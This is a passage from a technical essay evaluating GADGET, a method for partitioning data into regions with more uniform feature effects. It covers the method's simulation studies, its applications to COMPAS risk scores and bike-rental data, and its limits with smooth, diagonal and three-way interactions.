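In the other runs, GADGET cut on $x_1$ first. It never used $x_2$, which has no effect. With the neural network, GADGET-SD also made an unnecessary second cut in seven runs and GADGET-PD in one. Thirty runs are enough to distinguish PD from ALE, but SD and ALE differ by only one run in their choice of first cut. Despite its perfect score, ALE could have a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

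Herbinger and colleagues attribute PD's errors to extrapolation. At the highest correlation, $x_1$ always lies within 0.3 of $0.7x_3$, so an observation with $x_3=0.5$ must have an $x_1$ between 0.05 and 0.65. But its ICE curve runs from −1 to 1, so about 70% of the curve consists of predictions for combinations that never occur. A neural network's predictions tend to oscillate in such areas, which adds to the measured risk. The GAM was given the right structure, which probably kept its predictions there more orderly.

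The correlation also leaves the network little data from which to learn the interaction. In 89% of the observations, $x_1$ and $x_3$ have the same sign, so the switching term equals $3|x_1|$, which is a main effect. Using $3|x_1|$ everywhere would increase a model's mean squared error by only about 0.06, whereas leaving out the interaction increases it by 3 when the features are independent.

Checking accuracy would not reveal the problem. The network's mean squared error on new data was 0.104 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the noise variance of 0.09. At a correlation of zero, where GADGET-PD made no mistakes, the network's error was higher, at 0.152.

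If a model matched the formula everywhere, GADGET-PD would split on $x_3$, because splitting it at zero would still remove all of the risk, while splitting $x_1$ at zero would remove roughly 85%. The networks had evidently learned the switch where the data lie, because GADGET-ALE found it in all 30 of them. GADGET-PD's errors came from extrapolated predictions, which GADGET-ALE mostly avoids.

GADGET-SD falls between the two because its Shapley values are computed at values of $x_1$ that occur in the data but still require some extrapolation.

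### Five regions defined by nested switches

The second study tests whether GADGET can find interactions among three or four features. The outcome is $x_1$ multiplied by a slope, plus a little noise, and the slope depends on four other features:

| True region | Slope of $x_1$ | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3\le 0$ and $x_4\le 0$ | 4 | 25% |
| $x_3\le 0$ and $x_4>0$ | 1 | 25% |
| $x_3>0$, $x_5\le 0$ and $x_2>0$ | −1 | 12.5% |
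| $x_3>0$, $x_5\le 0$ and $x_2\le 0$ | −3 | 12.5% |
| $x_3>0$ and $x_5>0$ | −5 | 25% |

All five features are independent. $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the others are uniform between −1 and 1. Herbinger and colleagues drew 1,000 observations and fitted two models: a random forest, and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, for which they specified in advance which features could interact. The models explained about 97% and 98% of the variance in new data. GADGET had $x_1$ as its only feature of interest and could cut on the other four, with $\gamma=0.1$. They again ran 30 repetitions.

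Every version made its first cut on $x_3$ in every run. The correct next cuts are on $x_4$ where $x_3\le 0$ and on $x_5$ where $x_3>0$. The table shows how often each version made these cuts and how many regions it ended with.

| Version | XGBoost: cut on $x_4$ / $x_5$ | Random forest: cut on $x_4$ / $x_5$ | Median regions, XGBoost / random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GADGET-PD | 90% / 90% | 63% / 73% | 5 / 5 |
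| GADGET-ALE | 93% / 93% | 80% / 90% | 7 / 9 |
| GADGET-SD, recomputed | 87% / 87% | 73% / 90% | 5 / 5 |
| GADGET-SD, old values | 10% / 10% | 3% / 13% | 2 / 2 |

No version chose a wrong feature for these second-level cuts, and every failure came from stopping too early. With XGBoost, the first three versions also made the last true cut, on $x_2$, in 87% to 93% of runs.

Herbinger and colleagues had predicted that GADGET-SD would perform poorly without recomputation, and the formula shows how this happens. For ICE curves and derivatives, the risk of $x_1$ is proportional to the variance of its slope. That variance is 11.5 over the whole dataset and averages 2.5 after the cut on $x_3$, so the first cut removes 78% of the risk. Cuts on $x_4$ and $x_5$ then remove another 9.8% each. With $\gamma=0.1$, a second-level cut must remove at least a tenth of what the first cut removed, which is 7.8%,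 so GADGET makes both cuts.

The old Shapley values change these numbers. Most of the effect of $x_3$ comes from its two-way interaction with $x_1$, and $x_1$ receives half of that interaction. The effects of $x_4$ and $x_5$ depend partly on three-way interactions, and $x_1$ receives only a third of those. The table compares the reductions for a model that matches the formula exactly.

| Local effects | Removed by first cut | Removed by cut on $x_4$ | Minimum with $\gamma=0.1$ |
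|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves or derivatives | 78% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Shapley values, recomputed | 77% | 10.5% | 7.7% |
| Shapley values, old | 84% | 7.3% | 8.4% |

The old Shapley values therefore still show the interaction with $x_4$, but the cut narrowly misses the threshold and would pass with $\gamma=0.08$. With $\gamma=0.15$, which is within the range Herbinger and colleagues recommend, the correct second-level cuts would fail for every version. The gap between 10% and 90% in the simulation depends heavily on the stopping rule and would probably be much smaller at a slightly lower $\gamma$.

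The narrow margin may also explain why GADGET-PD missed about a third of the correct cuts on $x_4$ in the random forest. If a forest slightly underestimates the difference between slopes of 4 and 1, the reduction can fall below the minimum. Herbinger and colleagues suggest only that the forests may have learned different effects.

### Why ALE made too many cuts

GADGET-ALE found the true cuts most reliably, but it often kept cutting afterwards and produced up to 16 regions. These extra cuts separate observations that have the same true slope, so a reader may see a distinction that isn't in the formula.

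Herbinger and colleagues don't explain the extra cuts, although they note in their tests of PINT that ALE is sensitive to the size of its intervals. Tree-based models could make this worse because their predictions change in steps. Moving $x_1$ across a narrow interval changes the prediction by a whole step or not at all. Two observations with the same overall slope can have their steps in different places, and GADGET-ALE counts that difference as heterogeneity.

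The stopping rule does little to prevent spurious cuts at this depth. The true cut on $x_2$ removes only about 2% of the original risk, so the next cut below it needs to remove just 0.2%. Random variation can easily produce a reduction of that size.

Steps can't fully explain the extra regions, however, because GADGET-ALE also produced the most regions in the spurious-interaction study, where the model was a smooth support vector machine. The steep derivatives that neural networks produce around a jump don't explain the extra cuts in that study either. Those are derivatives with respect to the feature that causes the switch, and GADGET measured only the effect of $x_1$.

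### How demanding the tests are

Both formulas suit a decision tree. Every switch is abrupt, depends on one feature at a time and happens at zero, so each correct cut divides the data in half. In the nested example, the most important switch also comes first, which helps a greedy search. A harder test would give $x_1$ a slope of 3 when $x_3$ and $x_4$ have the same sign and −3 otherwise. Four regions would describe this perfectly, but cutting either feature at zero leaves both slopes equally common on each side. GADGET could therefore stop before making the second cut, which would separate them. Herbinger and colleagues say that the method works well if interactions are "not overly local" and observations fall into groups with similar effects.

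The studies also give GADGET few chances to choose a wrong feature. The correlation study has one irrelevant feature, $x_2$, and the nested study has none, since all four split features affect the slope somewhere. Both studies do little to test GADGET's main innovation, the search for regions that suit several features at once. In the nested study, $x_1$ is the only feature of interest, so GADGET-PD is identical to REPID. The correlation study uses a shared search, but one split is enough for all its features.

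For the nested example, Herbinger and colleagues report which features were split and how many regions resulted, but not where the splits fell or how many observations ended up in the correct region. The median number of regions was five, which is the true number, but this doesn't prove that the regions themselves are correct.

It is also hard to tell whether an error comes from the model or the search. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), a benchmark for methods that score pairs of interacting features, addresses this by explaining both the true formula and a model fitted to the data in each simulated experiment. Any error in explaining the formula must come from the explanation method. Herbinger and colleagues used only fitted models, so when GADGET missed the cut on $x_4$ in a random forest, the forest may have learned the interaction poorly, or the search may have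 stopped too soon. Running GADGET on the formula would settle the question with little extra work.

Nobody outside the circle of GADGET's developers appears to have tested whether it recovers known regions. The closest follow-up is *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, which uses GADGET's heterogeneity measure to build a prediction model. In one of its simulations, the curve of $x_3$ takes four shapes depending on the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$. An additive model with one curve per feature reached an $R^2$ of 0.476, and adding two-way interactions raised this to 0.711. The model with regional curves reached 0.990, which would be hard to achieve if the regions were badly wrong.

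This supports the measure more than the GADGET algorithm, because the model grows a separate tree for each feature and then refits the curves to the data. The simulation also tests the model's predictions without checking the regions directly. It is also unclear whether the work is independent of GADGET, because its first author leads the team behind a Python package for regional effects, described in *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024), and that team includes three of GADGET's authors.

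## What has GADGET shown on real data?

Besides the emails, Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET to risk scores for criminal defendants and to hourly bike rentals. In both cases the regional curves show patterns that don't appear in the global curves, but the percentages reported with them need careful reading.

### Risk scores for defendants

COMPAS is a commercial system that estimates for US judges whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica collected COMPAS's scores for violent reoffending and labelled them as high or low risk. Herbinger and colleagues trained a support vector machine to predict this risk label for 3,373 defendants listed as African-American or Caucasian. The model used age, the number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, ethnicity and gender. Ethnicity and gender count as "inadmissible" features, meaning that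 a risk score should not depend on them.

Predicted risk falls with age in the global PD curves. It rises steeply with the number of prior crimes up to about ten, then declines slightly. On average, the model predicts a slightly higher risk for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and for women than for men. The ICE curves behind these averages differ widely. PINT kept all five features.

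With all five features in both $S$ and $Z$, GADGET-PD split first on age, at about 32, and then on the number of prior crimes, at 4.5. Splitting the data into these four regions reduced the total risk by 86%.

| Region | Predicted risk of reoffending | Differences by ethnicity and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, up to 4 prior crimes | High at about 20, then falls quickly with age | Larger |
| Younger, 5 or more prior crimes | High, falls slowly with age | Slight |
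| Older, up to 4 prior crimes | Low | Slight |
| Older, 5 or more prior crimes | Falls slowly with age | Larger |

The regional plots show two groups that deserve a closer look. An auditor who saw only the global plots would miss them and conclude that ethnicity and gender matter little everywhere. One possible reason for the pattern is that predicted risk in the other two groups is already near its maximum or minimum, so no feature can change it much.

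The 86% probably overstates how well the cuts separate different effects. Both cuts fall on features of interest, and GADGET-PD favours such cuts even when they leave different slopes mixed together, as in the switch example. The reductions for ethnicity and gender don't have this problem, because the tree never cut on either feature. The curves are better evidence of an interaction than the 86%, since risk falls quickly with age for defendants with few prior crimes and slowly for the rest.

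However, ethnicity and gender had little influence on the splits, because binary features add little to GADGET-PD's sum. The regions were therefore chosen mainly to explain the effects of age and prior crimes. An audit of ethnicity could put only ethnicity in $S$ and the other features in $Z$, and it might find larger differences in regions that this tree does not include.

Herbinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with GADGET-SD. It made the same first cut and removed 87% of the risk, but it placed the second cut at 2.5 prior crimes instead of 4.5. Defendants with three or four prior crimes therefore move from the "few" group to the "many" group. Neither threshold marks an obvious break in the model's behaviour, so an auditor should not treat either as one.

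The analysis also reveals little about COMPAS itself. The support vector machine imitates the commercial system's scores using five features, and Herbinger and colleagues point out that they can't draw conclusions about COMPAS from it. If COMPAS uses other information that is correlated with ethnicity, the influence of that information can appear as an effect of ethnicity in the support vector machine. And because the label is a risk category, the results don't show whether the defendants reoffended.

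The differences describe how the fitted model's predictions change when the entry for ethnicity or gender changes, so they aren't causal either. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias from its training data, but finding out whether the justice system treated comparable defendants differently would require a different kind of study.

### Hourly bike rentals

For the bike data, Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest to predict hourly rentals in the Capital Bikeshare scheme from ten features. They used the ALE versions of PINT and GADGET because several of the features, such as season, temperature and perceived temperature, are correlated.

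PINT kept only the hour and working day. For the other eight features, nearly all of the shuffled risks were larger than the real one. If the shuffled forests were a fair baseline for features without interactions, some of the eight real risks would fall in the middle of the shuffled ones. The forests evidently produced more accidental heterogeneity from shuffled outcomes than from real ones. This guards against false alarms but leaves a weak interaction little chance of passing the test.

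With the hour and working day as both $S$ and $Z$, GADGET split the input space once, by working day, and reduced the two features' combined risk by 88%. The regional curves separated the commuter peaks on working days from the midday demand on other days, but the effect of the hour still varied noticeably among working days.

Gkolemis and colleagues found the same division with their Python package, Effector, which looks for regions one feature at a time. Rentals peaked at about 7:30 and 17:00 on weekdays and between 13:00 and 16:00 at weekends. Their global curve kept both commuter peaks rather than blurring the two patterns into a midday rise, presumably because weekdays make up most of the data. It therefore misrepresented mainly the weekends.

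### When a cut helps only one feature

Temperature failed PINT, but it seems likely to affect when people ride, so Herbinger and colleagues added it to both $S$ and $Z$ and ran GADGET again. The first split was still on working day. GADGET then split the working days by temperature, which reduced the heterogeneity of the hour's effect by a further 15%. The heterogeneity of temperature's effect fell by only 3% over the whole tree.

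They conclude that interactions can be asymmetric. By Friedman and Popescu's definition they can't be, because the mixed derivative is the same whichever feature comes first. What can be asymmetric is the benefit of a cut, as the model $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ shows. Let $x_1$ stand for the hour and $x_2$ for temperature, both independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The local effects in GADGET-ALE are the derivatives:

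$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 1 + x_2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = 1 + x_1$$

The effect of the hour varies because temperature ($x_2$) varies. Splitting temperature at zero lowers the variance of $x_2$ within each region from 1/3 to 1/12, which removes 75% of the hour's risk. The split doesn't reduce temperature's risk, because that risk comes from variation in the hour, and each region still contains every hour. Only a split on the hour would reduce it.

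We should therefore expect a low reduction for temperature after a cut on temperature, even if the two features interact strongly. Herbinger and colleagues take the 3% reduction as support for PINT's result, but it is a share of temperature's own risk, so it doesn't show whether that risk was large to begin with.

Some evidence suggests that temperature does interact with the hour. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* fits a separate tree for each feature to bike-sharing data. The tree for temperature splits on the hour, because temperature matters during the day but barely at night. In the forest of Herbinger and colleagues, the interaction may have been weaker because other features could carry some of the same information as temperature. One of its ten features was the number of casual riders in the same hour, which is part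 of the total that the forest predicts and probably rises in warm weather.

The asymmetry matters when choosing $S$ and $Z$. PINT tests whether a feature's own effect varies, so it is suited to choosing $S$. A feature belongs in $Z$ if cutting on it makes the effects of other features more uniform, which PINT doesn't test. Using PINT's selection for both sets excluded a cut that improved the curve for the hour.

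An analyst can also add features to $Z$ from domain knowledge, or keep PINT's features as $S$ and put every feature in $Z$. For the bike data, the second option would mean evaluating two risks for cuts on ten features at each step. That makes 20 combinations of risk and split feature, compared with four when each set has two features and 100 when each has all ten. But with every feature in $Z$, GADGET could cut on a correlated stand-in, such as season instead of temperature.

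### Why 36% and 90% can describe the same cut

In the bike example from mlr-org's R package, GADGET-PD and GADGET-ALE both made the first cut on working day and produced identical regions. However, the cut removed 36% of the total risk with GADGET-PD and 90% with GADGET-ALE. The two versions start from different totals that weight the features differently.

The weights are easy to see in a small model, $f = x \cdot w$, where $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and $w$ is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, like a working-day indicator. The model contains only the interaction between $x$ and $w$. With the settings from the package's example, 20 grid values for PD and 10 intervals for ALE, the average risk per observation is as follows.

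| Version | Risk of $x$ | Risk of $w$ | Share of $w$ in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GADGET-PD | 7.4 | 0.67 | 8% |
| GADGET-ALE | 0.04 | 1.33 | 97% |

GADGET-PD counts $x$ at 20 grid values and $w$ at two. In GADGET-ALE, the local effect of $x$ is the change in the prediction across one interval, which is 0.2 or −0.2 because the interval is 0.2 wide. The local effect of $w$ is the full change from one category to the other, which can be as large as 2. Narrower intervals would reduce the risk of $x$ further but would not change the risk of $w$.

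In the bike example, most of the 90% reduction comes from the risk of the working-day feature itself, which any cut on that feature reduces to zero. For hour and temperature together, however, the first cut removed a little under 60% of the ALE risk.

The rest of the gap probably comes from temperature. PD compares whole curves, so a small difference in slope becomes a large difference in height at the ends of the temperature range. Cutting on working day does little to reduce the differences between day and night. Cutting on temperature afterwards removed another 54% of the total risk for GADGET-PD, but less than 9% for GADGET-ALE.

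Despite these percentages, the two trees are almost the same. GADGET-PD split temperature at 0.45 on days off and at 0.51 on working days, while GADGET-ALE split it at 0.47 on both. Judging by the region sizes, only 41 of the 1,000 hours fell in a different region. An analyst comparing PD with ALE will therefore learn more from the split points and the regional curves than from the total reductions.

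The ALE output also qualifies the argument about one-sided cuts, because its cuts on temperature removed 82% of temperature's own risk, compared with 3% in the analysis by Herbinger and colleagues. An interaction that changes fairly sharply near the cut could produce such a large reduction, but a smooth product of two features would not. The forest in the package's example was trained on only three features and 1,000 observations, so it may have learned a different interaction from the forest with ten features.

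The package is a development version with no published release. It computes ALE values itself, but for PD the user first has to compute ICE curves with another R package, iml. It doesn't include GADGET-SD, so reproducing the second COMPAS analysis requires the original research code, which Herbinger and colleagues have also made public.

### Use by other groups

As of late 2026, no group outside the developers' circle appears to have published an analysis of real data with GADGET itself. Other researchers mostly cite it as related work. For instance, *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that shows which features interact in a single prediction, and contrasts this with GADGET's search for subgroups across the whole dataset. In 2024, Gkolemis and colleagues planned to extend Effector with regions for several features at once, "as in GADGET".

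The most extensive use of GADGET's ideas on real data is in the 2026 paper on locally additive models, which tests them on 24 regression and classification datasets. The locally additive models never did worse than an additive model with one curve per feature, and on more than half of the datasets they matched or beat a model that also included two-way interactions. On the bike data, they closed 83% of the gap in prediction error between those two models. They needed about eight more curves than the purely additive model. This suggests that a few regions per feature can capture much of the interaction in ordinary datasets, though the regions may have to differ between features.

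The same work includes a test with readers, which Herbinger and colleagues did not do for GADGET. Each of the 25 participants answered questions using both regional curves and heat maps of two-way interactions, and they answered more accurately with the curves. The study didn't test a single set of regions shared by every feature, as in GADGET, so it remains unclear whether shared regions are easier to read than separate ones.

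## Why are some interactions hard to explain by regions?

Regions work well when a feature's effect switches from one pattern to another, as the effect of the hour does between working days and days off. Other effects change gradually with a second feature, or depend on a combination of features that no single cut separates. GADGET can often still lower the risk by making more cuts, but each cut adds curves to read and leaves fewer observations for each curve.

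### Effects that change gradually

Herbinger and colleagues call an interaction abrupt if a feature's effect changes suddenly at some value or category of another feature, and smooth if the effect changes gradually. A single split of the input space can remove an abrupt interaction, but removing a smooth one may take many splits.

The simplest smooth interaction is $f = x_1x_2$, with independent features that are uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of $f$ in $x_1$ is $x_2$, so it takes every value from −1 to 1. The GADGET paper doesn't work through this case, but we can calculate the result from its formulas for the loss and the risk. We set $S=Z=\{1,2\}$, use centred ICE curves, and cut $x_2$ into $K$ slices of equal width. As in the switch example, we divide each risk by the number of observations and grid values in the whole dataset.

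1. Before any cut, the curves of $x_1$ are $x_1x_2^{(i)}$ and their average is zero. The risk of $x_1$ is the mean of $x_1^2$ times the mean of $x_2^2$, which is 1/9. The risk of $x_2$ is also 1/9.
2. Inside a slice with midpoint $m$, the variance of $x_2$ is $1/(3K^2)$. The curves of $x_1$ lie $x_1(x_2^{(i)}-m)$ away from their average, so the risk of $x_1$ over all slices is $1/(9K^2)$.
3. The curves of $x_2$, centred within the slice, are $x_1^{(i)}(x_2-m)$. Their mean squared distance from the average is again $1/(9K^2)$, but each slice contains only $1/K$ of the grid values of $x_2$. The risk of $x_2$ is therefore $1/(9K^3)$.

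The share of the total risk that remains is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{K^2}+\frac{1}{K^3}\right)$$

Two slices leave 18.75% of the risk and four leave 3.9%, so GADGET-PD's $R^2_{Tot}$ would be 0.81 and 0.96. Both figures make the regional curves look better than they are, because the risk squares distances and so falls much faster than the distances do. With four slices, the slopes of $x_1$ are still typically a quarter as far from their average as they were before any cut. In the slice next to zero, the slopes range from zero to twice the regional average, however thin the slices are.

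More than half of the reduction from the first cut also comes from $x_2$, although its curves are no more alike in slope. Their slopes are the values of $x_1$, which still run from −1 to 1 in every slice. As with the cut on $x_1$ in the switch example, the risk falls only because the curves are shorter and have fewer grid values. The shorter range helps anyone who cares about the height of the prediction. Having fewer grid values only changes the counting, and without that change two slices would leave 25% of the risk instead of 18.75%.

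The table compares the remaining risk with how well the curves reproduce the model. The ALE column treats the local effects as exact derivatives.

| Slices of $x_2$ | Typical error in the slope of $x_1$, relative to one global curve | Variance of the predictions that the curves miss | Risk left, GADGET-PD | Risk left, GADGET-ALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 18.8% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 53.1% |
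| 8 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 50.8% |

When GADGET-SD recomputes the Shapley values, its risk falls exactly as the missed variance does. In GADGET-ALE, splitting on $x_2$ never lowers the risk of $x_2$ itself, so half of the total risk remains until the tree also splits on $x_1$. Splitting both features at zero gives four regions and leaves 25% of the risk.

Regions also turn a gradual change into steps. At $x_1=1$, the model's prediction rises steadily from −1 to 1 as $x_2$ does. With two slices, the regional curves give −0.5 for every negative $x_2$ and 0.5 for every positive one. The jump at $x_2=0$ comes from the cut, but a reader might attribute it to the model. The thresholds of 2.5 and 4.5 prior crimes in the COMPAS analysis may also be cuts through a gradual change. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* addresses a related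 problem in its plots. Moving the hour past a certain point can change which temperature curve applies, so the plot for the hour marks that point with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction of the jump. In GADGET, changing a feature that belongs to both $S$ and $Z$ can likewise change which curves apply.

A smooth interaction has no correct number of regions, so the number found depends on the stopping rule. For the exact product, GADGET-PD's first cut removes 81.25% of the risk, and the best next cut in either half removes 7.8%. With $\gamma=0.1$, the next cut would have to remove at least 8.1%, so the tree would stop at two regions.

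Results on fitted models are less regular. When Herbinger and colleagues tested PINT on the interaction $-2x_1x_2$, GADGET-PD usually made two or three cuts even with $\gamma=0.15$, presumably because the support vector machines had not learned an exact product. GADGET-ALE reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 with about seven regions, close to the 0.84 that the formulas give for eight equal regions, though some of its trees had 11 regions.

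Real interactions can be partly abrupt and partly smooth. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues split the bike data by working day and hour, but an interaction between hour and temperature remained. Temperature mattered less in the morning and at night, and more on the afternoons of days off and at commuting times on working days. For boosted trees, 30% of the difference between ICE and PD curves on test data remained after one level of splits, 12% after two and 4% after three. A neural network and a random forest gave similar figures. If these differences are squared, as in GADGET's risk, 4% corresponds to a typical distance of a fifth of the original. According to *GRANITE*, smooth effects may require many regions, and its method can leave two-way interactions intact and split only to remove interactions among three or more features.

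### When no single cut helps

Even an abrupt interaction can defeat a greedy search. Recall the case in which the slope of one feature depends on whether two others have the same sign. Its simplest form is

$$f = x_1 \cdot \text{sign}(x_2)\cdot \text{sign}(x_3)$$

where the sign is 1 for positive values and −1 for negative ones, and all features are again independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Cutting both $x_2$ and $x_3$ at zero gives four regions and removes all of the risk.

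Suppose $x_1$ is the only feature of interest and GADGET may cut on $x_2$ and $x_3$. The risk of $x_1$ is 1/3 before any cut and stays at 1/3 after a cut on either feature at any threshold, because slopes of 1 and −1 remain equally common on both sides. The first cut of the correct tree therefore looks no better than any other.

In a real sample the two slopes are never perfectly balanced, so some cuts lower the risk by chance. With 1,000 observations, a given cut would remove about 0.1% of the risk on average, and the best of many candidates somewhat more. If GADGET accepts such a cut, later cuts can still separate the slopes. For example, if the first cut is on $x_2$ at 0.8, a cut on $x_3$ at zero separates the slopes completely above that threshold. Below it, negative values of $x_2$ are slightly more common than positive ones, which is enough to make a cut on $x_3$ at zero worthwhile.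 A further cut on $x_2$ on each side then separates the slopes there too. The tree ends with six regions instead of four.

A stopping rule may end the splitting before the tree removes this risk. Herbinger and colleagues warn that too high a $\gamma$ can block the first split, which implies that the first split also has to reach some minimum. A cut that removes 0.1% of the risk would fall below any reasonable minimum. Theorem 3 applies to the example, because $x_1$ interacts only with features in $Z$. But the theorem guarantees zero risk only after enough cuts, and a tree that stops at the first unhelpful cut never makes them. An analyst would then see a flat curve for $x_1$ and an $R^2$ of zero. The high risk at the top of the tree would be the only sign of a strong interaction.

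The search works much better if all three features belong to both $S$ and $Z$. Each feature then has a risk of 1/3, so the total is 1.

| First cut | Risk left for $x_1$ | Risk left for $x_2$ | Risk left for $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ at 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| $x_1$ at 0 | 0.042 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.708 |

Cutting $x_2$ at zero removes a third of the total. It does nothing for $x_1$, but $x_2$ no longer changes sign within either region, so its curves become flat. Each half then has only a simple switch at $x_3=0$, and cutting there removes the rest. GADGET-PD thus reaches the four correct regions in three cuts. Including $x_2$ among the features of interest lets the search choose a first cut that helps with $x_1$ only after later cuts. But the useless cut on $x_1$ would remove nearly as much, 29%, so with a slightly different model the tree could choose that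 cut instead.

A smooth three-way interaction combines both difficulties. If $f = x_1x_2x_3$ and only $x_1$ is of interest, no first cut on $x_2$ or $x_3$ lowers the risk. Cutting both into $K$ equal slices leaves

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K^2}\right)^2$$

of the risk of $x_1$. Four regions leave 44%, 16 leave 12%, and 64 leave 3%. Every additional feature in a smooth interaction multiplies the number of regions again.

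Sudden changes are also hard to capture if the boundary runs diagonally. GADGET's regions are boxes, because each cut uses one feature. Suppose the slope of $x_1$ is 1 when $x_2+x_3$ is positive and −1 otherwise. Cutting $x_2$ and $x_3$ at zero gives four boxes, but the boundary crosses two of them and half of the risk remains. Each further halving of the risk requires cutting every box on the boundary into four. A tree that cuts only those boxes needs 10 regions to reduce the risk to 25%, and 22 to reach 12.5%.

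### What more regions cost the reader

The number of curves is the number of regions times the number of features of interest. The COMPAS analysis produced 20 curves and the email analysis 60. With 12 features, a tree of depth three can produce 96 curves, and a tree of depth six can produce 768. Herbinger and colleagues draw one plot per feature with the curves of all regions in it, so the number of plots doesn't grow with the number of regions. But at depth six, a plot could contain 64 curves and their bands, which would make it nearly as hard to read as the ICE plot it replaces.

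Having more regions also leaves fewer observations in each. If 1,000 hours of bike rentals fall evenly into 64 regions, each holds about 16. Requiring at least 40 observations per region would allow at most 25 regions, and an ALE curve with ten intervals would still have only about four observations per interval. Such a minimum also makes it impossible to explain an interaction that exists only in a small part of the data. If the effect of $x_1$ reverses where $x_2$ and $x_3$ both exceed 0.8, and the features are uniform as before, about 10 of 1,000 observations lie in that corner, which is too few to form a separate region.

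Finally, each level of splits adds a condition to a region's definition. A region such as "working day and temperature above 0.47" is easy to picture, but one with six conditions is harder, particularly if some of them narrow the same feature twice and others concern features not in the plot.

Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They advise growing a deep tree to remove as much heterogeneity as possible, or a shallow one to keep the number of regions small. They recommend a maximum of three to six levels, based on what worked in their own examples. None of their three analyses of real data ended with more than five regions, so those analyses provide little evidence that trees at the upper end of that range are readable as explanations.

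### Showing the interaction directly

For a smooth interaction between two features, one alternative is to plot both at once. The two-feature PD function averages the prediction over all the other features:

$$\hat f_{jk}^{PD}(x_j,x_k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f\bigl(x_j,x_k,x_{-jk}^{(i)}\bigr)$$

For $f=x_1x_2$, the two-feature PD surface is the product itself. A heat map of it is high in the two corners where the features have the same sign and low in the other two. It shows the whole interaction without adding a threshold that isn't in the model, which no number of regions can do. The surface also includes both features' main effects, so strong main effects can hide a weaker interaction. Like an ordinary PD curve, it requires extrapolation when the two features are correlated.

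A two-feature ALE plot shows only the interaction between the features. The method divides the plane into small rectangles and measures, in each one, how much the change in the prediction across one feature differs between the lower and upper edge of the other. Adding up these differences gives the surface. The method relies on predictions close to real data, but the reader has to combine the plot with the two separate ALE curves to get the full effect.

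Both plots fail for the three-way sign example for the same reason that single curves fail for two-way interactions. The PD surface for $x_1$ and $x_2$ averages over $x_3$, so the positive and negative values cancel. All three surfaces and all three single curves are flat, but the four regions describe the model exactly. A heat map within each region can help when a model contains both kinds of interaction, as with the hour and temperature on working days.

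Some prediction models contain two-way interactions by design. They add surfaces for selected pairs of features to a generalized additive model:

$$\beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

The curves and surfaces in such a model add up to the prediction, so nothing is hidden. But the 2026 paper on locally additive models describes two ways in which the surfaces make the model harder to read. A prediction no longer splits into one contribution per feature, because each surface belongs to two features jointly. And no single plot shows the whole effect of a feature. On the bike data, a reader had to combine one curve with seven surfaces to see the effect of the hour.

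Models with pair terms also can't represent a three-way interaction. For the sign example, the best such model predicts zero everywhere. Plotting a three-way term would require three input axes. Regional curves avoid this by restricting two of the features with simple conditions. On the bike data, the locally additive model has a separate curve for the hour on working days in the second year of the scheme. An ordinary line can show this three-way interaction only because two of the features have just two values each.

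Shapley interaction values apply the same idea to one prediction at a time. In the example $f=x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, the ordinary Shapley values at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0.5$ were 1.25 for $x_1$ and 0.75 for $x_2$. The interaction version gives 1 to $x_1$, 0.5 to $x_2$ and 0.5 to the pair. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, by Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, connects such values, for single features and for groups, to the terms of the functional ANOVA expansion.

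Hiabu and colleagues show that if these values include interactions up to the highest order in the model, they describe the model completely. Each term then depends only on its own features, so a term with one feature can be drawn as a curve and a term with two as a surface. The large number of terms is a problem, since twelve features form 66 pairs and 220 triples. Computing all the terms quickly becomes infeasible for a general model, but tree ensembles require less computation because each tree can be treated separately. If a model consists of one tree that uses two features and another that uses three different ones, this reduces the number of averages from 31 to 10.

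Interactions among three features are hard to display even when software can compute them. Showing only pairs doesn't solve this because, depending on the definition, the three-way part is either left out or mixed into the values for the pairs, making those values vary with a third feature.

*FINCH* can handle more than three features because it explains only one prediction. For a winter weekend, it first plots the average predicted rentals by hour over all the data. It then redraws the curve for weekends, and again for winter weekends, shading the change at each step. If few observations match exactly, it uses the most similar ones, at least 50 of them. It can add any number of features this way, but the reader learns only about one case and its neighbours, and the order in which the features are added affects what each step shows. FINCH avoids extrapolation by using only combinations that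 occur in the data, but its curves mix the effects of correlated features.

### How well people read interactions

The most direct evidence on readers' limits comes from psychology. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and colleagues asked 30 academics to complete written descriptions of interactions so that they matched a set of bar graphs (University of Queensland, 2005). Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. One comment about the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". With five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance.

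The effect of one feature under conditions on three others is a four-way interaction, and a fourth condition on a new feature makes it five-way. By this measure, a tree of depth three can strain an expert who tries to understand the whole pattern, and depth four can exceed what anyone can hold in mind. But Halford and colleagues chose problems that people could not easily break into smaller parts, and regions do break an interaction into parts. Someone who wants to know how the hour affects rentals on cold working days can find that region and ignore the rest. The limit therefore applies more to comparing all the regions at once, which an auditor may need to do, than to looking up a single case.

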